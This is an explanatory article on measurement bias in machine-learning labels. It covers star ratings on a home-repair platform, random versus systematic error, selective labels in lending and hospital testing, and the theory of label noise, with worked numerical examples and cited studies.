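# Measurement bias in labelled data: how the way labels are recorded distorts what AI systems learn

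## What a label measures, and how it can be wrong

Measurement bias in labelled data is a consistent error in the labels, the recorded answers from which a machine-learning model learns. A label may be a star rating, a hired worker's judgement or an entry in an administrative file. Bias arises when the procedure for producing labels gives answers that differ from what the model's builders wanted to know, in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur. A model trained on these labels reproduces the error along with everything else in them.

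Most predictive models come from supervised learning. The builders collect examples, each a set of facts about one case, and attach to each example a *label*, the answer recorded for that case. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. To check the result, the builders compare the model's outputs with labels they held back from the fitting. Both steps rely on labels for the correct answers, so if the held-back labels share the fault of the training labels, a model that has learned the fault will pass the check. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that supervised learning assumes labels measure the intended concept accurately. They treat labelling as a measurement process with errors of its own.

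### From a repaired tap to a training label

Suppose a platform lets households book plumbers, electricians and carpenters. Its owners want to predict whether a job will be done well, and they have years of star ratings to train a model on. What they want the label to measure is called the *target quantity*. In this example, it is whether an independent tradesperson who inspected the work a month later would pass it. The platform doesn't carry out these inspections, so it uses star ratings as the label instead.

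A plumber replaces the worn washer in a kitchen tap. The customer's impression of the visit already differs from the inspector's verdict. She can see that the dripping has stopped, but not whether the new washer is the right size, and a slow leak may not appear until weeks after the app has asked for her rating. She has also noticed many things unrelated to the washer, such as the plumber's manner, the hour of arrival and the size of the bill.

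Next she has to turn the impression into stars. Customers disagree about what the stars mean, and many give the top rating for any acceptable visit. Murray's article reports that 85 per cent of customers on a real home-services platform give five stars. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account of the same platform, says that four stars therefore counts as a low mark even when the customer means it as praise.

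Changing a rating scale can change how similar work is recorded. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) uses 69,971 observations from before and after a company replaced five-star ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Under the five-star system, non-white workers received lower ratings than white workers and earned 91 cents for each dollar paid to white workers for the same work. After the change, the researchers found neither gap. These data cover only male workers at one company, but separate experiments supported the finding.

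The app then stores the rating as a number, and the software can distort what the customer meant. A form that opens with five stars already selected records five for anyone who taps "send" without looking. If the plumber came twice, the system may attach the rating to the wrong visit.

To train a model that predicts "good" or "not good", the platform's engineers have to choose a cut-off in the star ratings. Because fives are so common, they count five stars as "good" and anything lower as "not good". A satisfied customer who saves five stars for exceptional work and gives a repair four has unknowingly labelled it "not good". If the cut-off were four stars, the same rating would have labelled the repair "good".

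Finally, the engineers join this label to the facts about the job (the trade, the district, the price, the plumber's experience) and add the row to the training data. The label is only "good" or "not good", so the row doesn't show whether a bad rating came from a dripping tap, a late arrival or a strict customer. Customers who never leave a rating cause a separate problem, *sampling bias*, which concerns which jobs enter the data and can occur even if every label is correct.

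### Random and systematic error

The usual way to describe such faults is a short equation:

observed value = true value + error

A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps onto a wobbly bathroom scale four times. It shows 69, 71.5, 70 and 69.5. Each reading may be wrong, but the errors are as likely to be high as low, and the four readings average 70. This is *random error*. Another scale is steady but reads two kilograms too high. It shows 72 every time, so the average of a thousand readings is still 72. This is *systematic error*. Averaging does not remove it because the error is in the same direction whenever the conditions are the same.

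JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". A scale that reads heavy only on carpet therefore has a systematic error too. The committee adds that a known systematic error can be corrected, and anyone who knows about the two kilograms can subtract them. But the error is hard to discover, because the readings of 72 all agree with one another. The US Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide for dietary surveys, concludes that researchers need a reference instrument, meaning another measure they can assume to be unbiased. An inspector would serve this purpose for the home-repair platform, but the platform doesn't have one.

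The error can also depend on who or what is being measured. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) first consider measuring one person's height repeatedly with a ruler. The average of these measurements approaches the true height if the ruler is unbiased. They then consider the heights that people state on dating websites. Earlier research had found that both men and women overstate their height there, but men do so more often and by more. An analyst who treats those errors as random noise will misestimate both people's heights and the height difference between men and women.

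A signed error, like one in kilograms, makes little sense for a label that can only be "good" or "not good". IUPAC's entry *systematic examination error*, written for chemists who sort samples into categories, instead uses the share of results that are wrong in a constant or predictable way. Suppose the platform has 1,000 rated jobs, of which the inspector would pass 800, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If every label had the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong, about 80 sound repairs would be labelled "not good" and about 20 poor ones "good". The recorded share of good work would fall from 80 to 74 per cent, because there are more sound repairs to mislabel, but no kind of job would be more likely than another to be mislabelled. Now suppose instead that all 100 wrong labels belong to sound repairs that cost more than the quote, because annoyed customers took off a star. These errors follow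 a pattern that the model can learn, so it will predict bad workmanship for jobs that seem likely to exceed their quotes.

*Measurement bias* is systematic error of this sort, caused by how people or software record or label a value. When the value is a label, some writers call it *label bias*. Measurement bias does not require prejudice. The annoyed customers in the example may have been fair about the bill.

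### Where the idea comes from

Other fields worked out most of this long before machine learning needed it. In psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a test score is a true score plus error, and a test's reliability is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores. Survey researchers apply the same equation to answers. Chew and colleagues give the example of someone who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours one time and four another. The simplest version of the model assumes that all error is random. Trochim's *Measurement Error*, a chapter of an online methods textbook, splits the error into a random part and a systematic part, to allow for errors that might affect most members of a group.

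When the equation is applied to labels instead of surveys, the true value belongs to the item being judged rather than to the person answering, and that person becomes part of the instrument. Chew and colleagues therefore divide the error in a label into parts due to the item, the labeller's stable habits, and the occasion. For the tap, these could be an intermittent drip that would mislead almost anybody, a customer who never gives five stars, and a customer who had a headache that day.

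Whether part of the error counts as random depends partly on the question. A strict customer makes a systematic error, because all her ratings are low. Among a plumber's several hundred customers, other people's generosity may offset her strictness if the platform assigns customers to plumbers more or less by chance. But if strict customers cluster in one district and one plumber serves it, their strictness becomes a systematic error in the labels for that plumber's work.

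Epidemiologists call this problem misclassification, as when a study records a sick person as healthy or an exposed person as unexposed. Misclassification is differential when its probability varies between the groups being compared. On the platform, customers may overlook faulty wiring behind a wall more often than a leaking tap, which would make electricians' work look better than it is, relative to plumbers' work. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* classifies misclassification as "information bias", separate from selection bias, which is the epidemiological counterpart to sampling bias. It also notes that systematic errors would persist in an infinitely large study.

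Within machine learning, one widely used map of these faults is that of Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. They list seven sources of harm. Four of them (aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias) concern how developers build, test and use a model. The other three concern the data:

- Historical bias arises even from perfectly measured and sampled data, when the world that the data describe is itself unjust. If the plumbing trade long refused to train some groups, flawless inspections would still record fewer skilled plumbers among them.
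- Representation bias arises when the data contain too little of some part of the population. A platform that started in one city has few farmhouses in its records.
- Measurement bias arises in choosing, collecting or computing the features and labels. The recorded quantity may oversimplify the idea behind it, as when a college treats a grade average as student success. The method of measurement may differ between groups, as when a company counts errors more strictly at one factory than at another. Or the accuracy may differ, as when doctors miss a condition more often in some patients.

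Suresh and Guttag motivate the separation with two imaginary models that both perform badly for women. The first detects heart attacks from hospital records, and it improves when its developer adds more records of women who had heart attacks. The second predicts the suitability of job applicants from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. Its developer also adds many more women, but the model does not improve, because the new ratings come from the same source. In their notation, a sampling function *s* selects cases from the population, and a separate function *t* turns the true outcome into the recorded label. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*. On the home-repair platform, *t* includes every step between the washer and the recorded word "good", and another million rated jobs would go through the same steps.

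### Conflicting uses of "bias" and "label noise"

Suresh and Guttag keep the word "bias" mainly because of precedent, and admit that it is heavily overloaded. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) shows how much its meaning varies, using a statistical analysis of recurring vocabulary in the abstracts of 6,520 AI papers. In some of that research, "bias" means an adjustable technical parameter or a deliberate design choice that helps an algorithm, while elsewhere it means discrimination against a group of people.

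Even the full phrase "measurement bias" has more than one meaning. JCGM defines it as an estimate of a systematic error, so the bias of a scale that reads too heavy is the figure a technician arrives at after testing it. Suresh and Guttag use the phrase for the fault itself, and they apply it to the model's inputs as well as its labels.

The term "label noise" is also used inconsistently. Chew and colleagues criticise much of the machine-learning literature for treating it as uniform or purely random, while other writers divide it into a random and a systematic part. The narrow usage can mislead a team into expecting more data to average out the errors, even when the errors are systematic. From here on, label noise means any gap between the recorded label and the target quantity, whether random or systematic, and measurement bias means the systematic error from recording or labelling.

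### Two hard cases

Suppose a manager at the platform suspends a plumber out of personal dislike, and the file records the suspension accurately. The label is correct for a model that forecasts suspensions. The decision was unjust, but that is a case of historical bias. If the model instead forecasts poor workmanship, the same label is an error, and a systematic one if the manager's dislikes follow a pattern. We can therefore judge whether a column of data has measurement bias only after stating the target quantity.

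*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on AI as a measuring tool in research, distinguishes observational validity from construct validity. Observational validity concerns whether a procedure measures its stated target, and construct validity concerns whether that target answers the question that prompted the work. Builders can immediately improve observational validity by saying that they only meant to predict recorded suspensions. But if they use the forecasts to decide which plumbers get work, they still have to explain why a suspension is a good reason to withhold it.

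The other hard case is a label that correctly answers the wrong question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for forum comments. For each set they used 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled every item under each of two conditions. One group saw no rule and reported only whether certain features were present, such as whether a dog was large. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting any listed feature as a violation. The other group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it.

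The feature reports produced more violations than the direct judgements in all four settings, although logically the two procedures should agree. The average gap in the share of labellers whose answers amounted to "violation" was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the labellers who reported features what the features were for did not close the gap. Models trained on the feature reports found violations where people judging directly found none, and the loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise to the training data.

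The two kinds of label can differ without any labeller making a mistake. Someone who calls a dog large has fairly answered the question asked. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt in close cases. They call the resulting gap measurement error. Under the definition above it is measurement bias, but only if the target quantity is what people would decide when asked to apply the rule. The researchers leave open whether people should instead settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. If so, the feature reports are accurate and the direct verdicts are lenient. The experiment, whose participants all came from one online labour marketplace, shows that the two kinds of label differ and in which direction, but it cannot show which kind is correct.

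Star ratings on the home-repair platform are a clearer case, because the owners have said what they want to know. Five stars may be an accurate answer to "Were you pleased with the visit?", but it is wrong as a label for the quality of the repair when a friendly plumber has fitted a washer badly. If customers regularly give an extra star for friendliness, the labels are wrong in a consistent direction. The customer cannot see the washer, but asking her a month later whether the tap drips would get closer to the target quantity.

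## Wrong labels and unrepresentative samples

Many customers never rate a job. Missing ratings can mislead the platform about its plumbers, and so can mistaken ratings from other customers. The two problems sometimes cause the same error, but they need different remedies. Engineers can correct for missing ratings if they know which customers tend not to leave them, but that doesn't fix ratings that are wrong.

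### Two separate probabilities

Every job has a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the recorded facts about the job, such as the trade, the district and the price, and *y* is its true outcome, meaning whether the inspector would pass the work. The job has a true outcome even if nobody ever learns it. The variable *S* equals 1 if the job enters the training data with a label, and 0 if it doesn't. The label that the platform records is *ỹ* ("y-tilde").

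Sampling bias depends on the probability that a job with given facts and a given outcome enters the data:

P(S = 1 | x, y)

If this probability is higher for some jobs than for others, the data contain too many of some pairs and too few of others, although every pair in the data is correct. Label error depends on the probability of each possible label for a job that has entered:

P(ỹ | x, y)

With perfect labels, *ỹ* always equals *y*. With imperfect ones the job is in the data, but the model learns from (*x*, *ỹ*) instead of (*x*, *y*). The two probabilities correspond to Suresh and Guttag's sampling function *s* and labelling function *t*, and a data set can have faults in both. The number of training examples with facts *x* and label *ỹ* is then proportional to

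the sum over y of P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) × P(ỹ | x, y)

A skewed sample does more damage when *S* depends on the outcome. Suppose city customers rate more often than rural ones, but customers within each area are equally likely to rate good and bad work. The data contain too few rural jobs, but the proportion of good work among them is about right. The platform knows how many rural jobs it arranged, so it can correct the shortage by giving each rated rural job more weight. But if dissatisfied customers rate more often than satisfied ones, the proportion is wrong within every area, and the platform's other records do not show by how much. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

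The terminology varies here too. Google's guide to bias for machine-learning practitioners uses "selection bias" for any case where the examples do not reflect the real distribution. It divides this into coverage bias (the collectors never approach some group), non-response bias (some people they approach do not take part) and sampling bias (they do not randomise properly). Sampling bias in the broader sense used here includes all three.

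### The same 10,000 jobs in three databases

Suppose the platform has arranged 10,000 jobs, and an inspector would pass 8,000 of them. The true share of good work is then 80 per cent.

In case (a), every rating is correct, but customers rate only 20 per cent of the good jobs and 60 per cent of the bad ones. The database holds 1,600 good jobs and 1,200 bad ones, so 57 per cent of the rated work appears good. An engineer who knows the two response rates can correct the bias by counting each rated good job as 1/0.2 = 5 jobs and each rated bad job as 1/0.6, or one and two-thirds. The weighted totals are 8,000 good jobs and 2,000 bad ones, which gives the true share of good jobs, 80 per cent. Statisticians call this method *inverse-probability weighting*.

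The platform cannot observe the separate response rates for good and bad jobs, 0.2 and 0.6. It knows only the overall rate of 0.28, because 2,800 of 10,000 customers responded, and dividing both counts by 0.28 leaves the share of good jobs at 57 per cent. The same 1,600 good and 1,200 bad ratings would also arise if only 5,000 jobs were good and customers rated 32 per cent of the good jobs and 24 per cent of the bad ones. Without outside knowledge, the true share could be anything from 16 per cent, if all the unrated jobs were bad, to 88 per cent, if they were all good.

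In case (b), every customer leaves a rating, but some ratings are wrong. Customers record 5 per cent of the good jobs as bad, perhaps because of the bill, and 60 per cent of the bad jobs as good, perhaps because the fault is behind a wall. The database therefore shows 7,600 + 1,200 = 8,800 good jobs, or 88 per cent. Reweighting jobs by their chance of being rated leaves this figure unchanged, because every job was certain to be rated and so has a weight of 1. Recovering the true figure of 80 per cent requires an estimate of how often customers mislabel good and bad jobs.

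Case (c) starts from the same ratings as case (a), but the software stores "good" whenever a customer leaves no rating. This adds 7,200 good labels to the 1,600 that customers gave, so the database again shows 8,800 good jobs. Of the 7,200 jobs the software labelled, 6,400 were good and 800 were not.

| | (a) Some customers are silent | (b) Some customers are mistaken | (c) Software stores silence as "good" |
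|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a label | 2,800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Labelled "good" | 1,600 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Labelled "not good" | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Apparent share of good work | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Good jobs labelled "not good" | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Bad jobs labelled "good" | 0 | 1,200 | 800 |

Cases (b) and (c) have the same totals, but their individual labels differ. In case (c), non-response has turned into label error. Every job is now in the data, so *S* is always 1, and a bad job has a 40 per cent chance of being labelled "good" because 40 per cent of dissatisfied customers stayed silent. Every "not good" label in case (c) is right, whereas a third of those in case (b) belong to sound repairs. Case (c) is also easier to undo if the database records which ratings came from customers. The engineers can then delete the other ratings and return to case (a), though they would still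 need the response rates.

### Who chooses to leave a review

The response rates in case (a) are invented, but there is evidence that people with strong opinions respond more often. For *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. In each category, between 72 and 78 per cent of reviews gave four or five stars. A chart of the ratings looks roughly like a J, with a tall column at five stars, a shorter one at one star, and little between them. Even products that averaged three stars had both peaks, because their averages combined high and low ratings and few buyers had rated them as middling.

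To test whether such a pattern simply reflects polarised tastes, the researchers gave one music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to review it, and 60 did. About 90 per cent of their ratings were between two and four stars, while 3 per cent were five stars and 7 per cent were one star. On Amazon, almost half of the reviews of the same CD gave five stars and 17 per cent gave one. The average rating was 3.12 in the experiment and 3.54 on Amazon.

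Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of self-selection. People who expect to dislike a CD don't buy it, which raises the average rating (*purchasing bias*). Among buyers, those with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review, which leaves fewer ratings in the middle (*under-reporting bias*). Students who felt more strongly about the CD also said they would be more willing to review it on Amazon. But the experiment used a single CD, and the students had not chosen to buy it. They differed from Amazon's reviewers in both kinds of self-selection, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

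The researchers also model this explanation formally. A buyer's experience is *u* = *q* + *v*, where *q* is the product's quality and *v* is a normally distributed personal component with mean zero. She buys only if *u* is at least the price, and she writes a review only if *u* falls below a lower cut-off or above an upper one. As reviews accumulate, their average settles at *q* plus a constant that depends on the price and the cut-offs. The constant is zero only if the effects of the missing groups happen to cancel. For example, if everyone bought the product and the missing moderate reviews were symmetric around *q*, the average would be right even though the distribution had the wrong shape. Otherwise, more reviews make the average more precise but don't remove the bias.

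The model assumes that every reviewer reports her experience truthfully, so all of the bias comes from *S*. This assumption is reasonable when the target quantity is enjoyment of a CD, but less so when it is the quality of a repair.

Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive* describes a later analysis of hundreds of millions of reviews, with similar results. Many of the reviews were extreme, and most were favourable. This skew also affects what a model can learn about language. In an example from Google's guide, a model learns to recognise positive and negative book reviews from a website where most reviewers loved or hated the book. The model does worse on reviews with subtler wording because it has seen few of them.

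Some companies try to change who responds by emailing a random selection of customers to ask for a review. In *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*, Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022) write that these emails can bring in some of the "silent majority", but that such campaigns may rely on financial or social incentives, which can introduce their own biases. For example, a home-repair platform that offered a discount for every review might get more ratings but also more generous ones.

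### Correcting sparse feedback on language models

Amazon reviews lean towards praise, but feedback can also lean towards complaints. Operators of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, often collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from the few users who click. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that users respond far more often when something has gone wrong. In their simulation, every rating is correct, as in case (a), but the sample is unrepresentative because some topics attract more feedback than others and dissatisfied users are more likely to respond than satisfied ones.

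The researchers used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had scored for quality. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, as about 62 per cent did. They used software to group the prompts into 18 topics and discarded the roughly half that fitted none. They then hid the scores and simulated user feedback. In the simulation, satisfied users responded 2 to 12 per cent of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users up to ten times as often.

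A plain average of the resulting thumbs ratings put quality at 26 per cent, 36 percentage points too low. Weighting the feedback by each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38 per cent. This weighting corrects for topics that attract more feedback, but within each topic dissatisfied users still respond more often. As in case (a), there are more unknowns than observations. For each topic the operator observes two numbers, the amount of feedback and the positive share of it, but has three unknowns: the true quality, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. Many combinations of these three values fit the observations equally well.

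Morandi and Viswanathan therefore added outside knowledge about how people respond. Their most successful method assumes that satisfied users respond about 7 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often, with wide margins around both figures. It makes no comparable assumption about the quality of the answers, which it estimated at 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 to 72 per cent. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the interval contained the true value every time.

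The test favoured the method, however, because the assumed 7 per cent is exactly the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates. A real operator can't work out this rate from the number of thumbs up per conversation, because that number also depends on the quality the operator is trying to estimate. Morandi and Viswanathan answer that the margins are wide enough to allow for a rough guess. But when they removed the difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users, leaving no such bias to correct, their method missed the true value by 12.5 points, while the plain average missed by 2.5. The method also doesn't allow for mistaken ratings, so it would count a thumbs up for a confident but false answer as correct.

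### Outcomes hidden by an earlier decision

In many administrative records, an official's decision determines whether an outcome is observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017, with bail as their main example. A court may want to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether they would have appeared. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a similar example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only in cases that staff selected for investigation.

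D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the problem from his work with a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. If an AI system would have refused one of these borrowers, he could check whether that borrower had defaulted. If the system would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

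D'Amour uses a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues to show how large this blind spot is. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, the officers refused 100 whom the system would accept. If all 100 would have defaulted, the system makes 100 more errors than the officers on this group, and if all would have repaid, it makes 100 fewer. When both kinds of error count equally, the difference between officers and system could therefore fall anywhere within a range of 200 errors, however many approved borrowers the company follows. The range narrows if the company randomly assigns applicants to two sets of officers with different approval rules, because each set reveals some outcomes that the other would have hidden.

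Ordinary testing does not reveal the gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a bank measures its model's error on the available data, it tests the model only on people who received loans. The model may do much worse on people the bank has always refused.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for a skewed sample, such as weighting, often fail here as well, even when the data include every fact that influenced the decision. One reason is that decision-makers apply thresholds. If a bank never lends to people below a certain income, it has no repayment records for them, and no weight can make up for that. If it lends to only, say, 1 in 100 of them, each borrower counts as 100 people, and a single unusual case can swing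 the result.

Lenders sometimes guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes a careful version for credit scoring. A simple model predicts which rejected applicants would have defaulted, and the lender adds only the applicants with high-confidence predictions to its sample. The lender adds more predicted defaulters than predicted repayers because the accepted applicants include too few defaulters. This makes the sample more representative, but the new labels are predictions. If they are consistently wrong in one direction, the lender has replaced some of its sampling bias with measurement bias.

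### Missing tests stored as negative results

Hospital data contain a close counterpart to case (c). The labels used to train a model that predicts an illness often come from laboratory tests, and doctors test only some patients. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, report that many researchers label untested patients negative, as if tests had found them healthy. A practical reason for this is that a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to the much larger number of untested patients.

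Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the rule in one line:

ỹ = y × t

Here *y* is 1 if the patient is ill, and *t* is 1 if a doctor ordered the test. Assuming the test is accurate, a sick patient who was tested gets the label 1 × 1 = 1, and a sick patient who was not tested gets 1 × 0 = 0. A healthy patient gets 0 whether tested or not. All the errors are therefore missed illnesses, and they are most common where doctors test least. The platform's filled-in ratings follow the same rule, with *y* set to 1 for a bad repair and *t* set to 1 if the customer responded.

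Machine-learning researchers call learning from such data *positive-unlabeled learning*, because only the positive labels can be trusted. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines a "propensity score" as the probability that a true positive receives its label. For bad repairs in case (c) the score is 0.6, so dividing the 1,200 recorded complaints by 0.6 gives the true total of 2,000. In practice the score varies from one true positive to another. In the survey's example, a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on money and on how severe the symptoms are.

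Testing rates can also differ between groups of patients, which Chang and colleagues call *disparate censorship*. They compared 337,630 hospital admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from one Boston medical centre. For most of the common tests they checked, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, Black patients were significantly less likely to receive the test. The researchers caution that this does not prove undertesting, which would mean that patients with the same risk received different treatment. The comparison did not establish that the two groups had equal risk.

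Whether unequal testing makes a model less accurate for one group than for another depends on which group is undertested and how the groups differ. Chang and colleagues measured how reliably a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, using simulated patients whose true condition they knew. When the higher-risk group was undertested and doctors missed many of its illnesses, the gap in accuracy between the groups grew. When the lower-risk group was undertested, the gap in how well the model ranked patients within each group stayed at or below 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because that group had few illnesses to miss. No gap is expected either when the groups do not differ in their medical facts or in how those facts relate to illness. However, a model can rank patients equally well in both groups and still underestimate how many of them are ill.

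### Which fault does more harm

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the two faults by adding them to seven existing data sets, five of them tables of facts about people or communities and two of them collections of medical images. To create underrepresentation, they removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of a historically disadvantaged group from each set's training data. To create label bias, they changed the same percentages of the group's positive labels to negative. A positive label meant the more advantageous classification, such as a high income, a good credit risk or a disease that needs attention. They left the test data unchanged so that models could not score well by reproducing the added fault.

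Their main measure was the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model identifies. If a model identifies 70 per cent of the high earners among men and 50 per cent among women, the gap is 0.20. They also studied *proxies*, which here means input facts that reveal a person's group, as a first name can reveal gender. (A proxy label, by contrast, is a recorded quantity that replaces the target quantity.) They measured proxy strength by how well a second model could predict the group from the other facts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

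| Data set and groups compared | Gap with no added fault | Gap with group removed | Gap with 20% of positives flipped | Gap with all positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Local crime rates, by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Income, by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
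| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Label bias did more harm than unrepresentative sampling. Flipping all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight comparisons, while removing the group entirely did so in only two. Removing the group narrowed the gap in four others, though only the change for income by marital status was statistically significant. In the income data, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels produced the same gap as leaving women out.

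The flipped labels did the most damage where proxies were strong. None of the models received group membership as an input, but a model with strong proxies can still learn that positive labels are rarer for people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group. A model with weak proxies cannot separate the groups as easily, so the flipped labels lower its predictions for both. This happened in the employment data, where the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group too. The gap there was small partly because both groups were harmed. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time from two of the data sets, the flipped labels had less effect on the gap.

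The researchers conclude that when labels carry even a weak bias, it may be better to omit the disadvantaged group from training than to include it. The evidence for this is weaker. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, omitting the group gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one, income by marital status. The researchers urge readers not to use the results as an excuse for neglecting inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly to test models.

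The added label bias was also especially damaging because every flip went against the same group. The underrepresentation was comparatively mild because the researchers removed members of the group without regard to their outcomes. A model could still learn from the remaining people, provided that the same facts predicted the outcome in both groups. It would have more trouble with an illness whose symptoms differ between men and women, where more data can help, as in Suresh and Guttag's heart-attack example. The experiment also does not cover case (a), where a job's chance of entering the data depends on whether the work was good. Removing mostly a plumber's satisfied customers would lower his share of good work in the data, while removing half of his jobs at random would leave it about the same.

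## Why random label errors can average out and systematic ones do not

A common response to wrong labels is to collect more data and expect the mistakes to cancel out. On a platform with a million ratings, one customer who taps the wrong star should hardly matter. For some kinds of error, there is a mathematical proof that this works. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Each label is more likely to be right than wrong.
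2. Labels go wrong independently of one another.
3. The chance of a wrong label is unrelated to the features of the job (the recorded facts about it, such as the trade and the price) and to the group the worker belongs to.
4. Wrong labels therefore form no pattern of their own, so with enough examples the model will find the true one.

The third step fails when errors are systematic, as with the customers who took off a star because the bill exceeded the quote. A million more ratings would contain the same pattern.

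### When more data does help

The mathematical version of the argument goes back to Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), which studies how a program can learn a rule from examples that are sometimes mislabelled. In their model, each label independently has the same chance of being flipped to the opposite answer. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (1998), Kearns calls this the simplest type of "white" label noise and says it had become a common assumption in machine-learning experiments.

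Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out why learning still works. Call the chance of a flip ρ (the Greek letter rho), and suppose that a model is truly wrong about a share *R* of jobs. It disagrees with the recorded label if the model is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − ρ)*R*, or if the model is right and the label has flipped, which has probability ρ(1 − *R*). Adding these gives

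rate of disagreement = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*R*

With ρ = 0.2, a model that is wrong about 10 per cent of jobs disagrees with 26 per cent of the labels, and a model that is wrong about 30 per cent disagrees with 38 per cent. Both look worse than they are, but the better model still disagrees with fewer labels. The same holds for any two models as long as ρ is below one half. So, given enough data, an engineer who picks the model with the fewest disagreements will pick one close to the best.

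The noise does slow learning, because it shrinks the measured difference between these two models from 20 percentage points to 12. The number of examples needed for Angluin and Laird's guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Compared with clean labels, that is about 2.8 times as many examples at ρ = 0.2, 25 times as many at 0.4 and 100 times as many at 0.45. At ρ = 0.5 the labels carry no information about the correct answers, so no number of examples is enough.

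### What a model learns from wrong labels

Real customers make mistakes at varying rates. To see what a model learns from their labels, let η(*x*) (eta) be the true chance that a job with features *x* is good. For example, if the inspector would pass eight in ten tap repairs of a certain price in a certain district, η is 0.8 for those repairs. Let ρ₁ be the rate at which customers record good jobs as "not good", and ρ₀ the rate at which they record bad jobs as "good".

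A "good" label can arise in two ways. Either the job is good and the customer records it correctly, or the job is bad and the customer records it wrongly. The chance of a "good" label, written η̃(*x*) ("eta-tilde"), is the sum of the two probabilities:

η̃(*x*) = (1 − ρ₁)η(*x*) + ρ₀(1 − η(*x*))

Collecting the terms in η(*x*) gives

η̃(*x*) = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)η(*x*) + ρ₀

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general form of this formula, in which both error rates can vary from job to job. A flexible model trained on many such labels learns to predict η̃, because that is the share of jobs with features *x* that are labelled "good". More data bring its predictions closer to η̃, not to η.

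The platform might use the predictions to call each job good or bad, with a cut-off at 0.5, or to rank jobs and send a supervisor to the riskiest. Whether these uses still work depends on what determines the error rates. Researchers distinguish three kinds of label noise on this basis. Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen called them noise "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random" in a 2014 survey, but the table uses names that are easier to remember.

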